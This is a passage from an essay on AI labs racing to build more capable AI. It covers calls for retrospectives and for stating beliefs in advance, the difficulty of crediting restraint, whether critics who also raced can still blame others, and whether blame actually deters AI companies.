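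Ngo is not impressed by the retrospectives so far. He gives Christiano some credit for defending his work on RLHF in writing, but finds the defense too defensive to be a neutral account of what Christiano got right and wrong. The closest Geoffrey Irving has come to a retrospective is a post about why he joined a government AI institute. Ngo says almost none of the other most influential people, such as Yudkowsky, Shulman and Karnofsky, have written one.

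A retrospective comes too late to change the decision and may be distorted by hindsight. Ngo therefore also proposes that people state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, admit it if any of those beliefs turn out to be false, and announce any change in their reasons. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, Anthropic's staff could have responded more easily when the company began advancing them. Ngo prefers statements from individuals because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement.

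If OpenAI's founders had published Musk's 2016 forecast that DeepMind might create a "deep mind" within three years, they would have had to explain in 2019 why they were still hurrying. Publishing a belief only helps if it is specific enough to be proven wrong, which "Somebody will build AGI eventually" is not.

Sam Marks of Anthropic suggested another check in the comments. He asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his work. If he would, he is probably not doing it just to help Anthropic win. He added that he has been publishing less recently, which he called "maybe a bad sign".

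### Credit for holding back

All five decisions compared here are visible actions. The comparison leaves out decisions not to act, such as choosing not to found a laboratory. Jan Kulveit illustrated this problem in his reply to Ngo with the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom many people admire for leaving and warning the public about AI. Kulveit argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and that hardly anyone would then have noticed him. Philosophers have a similar bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they pay far more attention to blame than to praise.

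Restraint is hard to credit because it leaves so little evidence. As another commenter pointed out, someone who turned down a job at an AI company usually looks the same as someone who could not have got one.

One reader proposed that people who keep dangerous ideas to themselves could publish a hash of the idea, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but once someone else has made the discovery, the author can publish the original and anyone can check that it produces the same code. This would prove that the author had written the idea down earlier, but not that they could have made it work, which is usually the hard part. Another reader suggested charging people for the harm they do, much as a government taxes pollution, since harm is easier to see than restraint.

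The lack of credit matters partly because restraint is expensive. One commenter thought he could very likely earn ten times as much by working on capabilities. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep refusing such offers for years. He expects them to come to sincerely believe that the work is harmless or even helpful.

### When the critic has also raced

Musk complains about OpenAI while running his own AI company, and some of the people who signed the statement against Anthropic have AI companies to promote. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described two replies to such critics. "Look who's talking" is for critics who have done the same sort of thing, and "You're involved in it yourself" is for critics who helped bring about the act they condemn. Both replies show that the critic is in no position to make the criticism, but not that the criticism is false.

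In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd argues that both replies work only when they reveal that the critic isn't committed to the values in question. He imagines a Nazi commander who orders a guard to sound the alarm if any prisoners escape. An ordinary commander can't blame the guard for obeying. But suppose the commander secretly opposes the regime, gives the order to protect his cover, and chooses the guard he thinks most likely to show mercy. If the guard sounds the alarm anyway, this commander can blame him, even though he gave the same order.

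If Todd is right, people who once helped the race along can still criticise it. He also thinks critics can regain their standing by changing their values, although they shouldn't act as if they can't imagine how anyone could do what they once did. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and admits that prestige drew him there, meets this condition fairly well. Musk is in a weaker position because he is still racing. He could show he is serious by publicly offering to stop if his competitors do.

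Most critics have never had the chance to race. Todd is inclined to think that people lose their standing to blame others even if they only would have done the same. In *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, Isserow (2022) disagrees and counts only what critics have actually done. Isserow's view is easier to apply, since few of us know what we would have done in Altman's position if we had heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch.

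### Whether blame slows anyone down

Blame can deter people only if they expect it before they act and can avoid it by acting differently. If critics mostly blame those who keep good records, people will learn to keep fewer records. Ngo says he can trace Christiano's mistakes because Christiano wrote so much down, and that others influenced events in ways that are harder to trace. Christiano has therefore received more criticism than some people who may have done more harm.

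The former member of DeepMind's communications staff who recalled its advice on questions about extinction also said that the company aimed for good publicity or none. A researcher who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring afterwards. The commenter was still too cautious to say much about relations with other laboratories. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that fear of criticism changed what DeepMind's researchers said more than what they built.

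Blame may also slow down the wrong companies because, as Scott Alexander warned, shame mostly affects those capable of feeling it. Critics can reduce both problems by being harder on a company that refuses to explain a launch than on one that admits a mistake, and by naming the companies that offered to wait.
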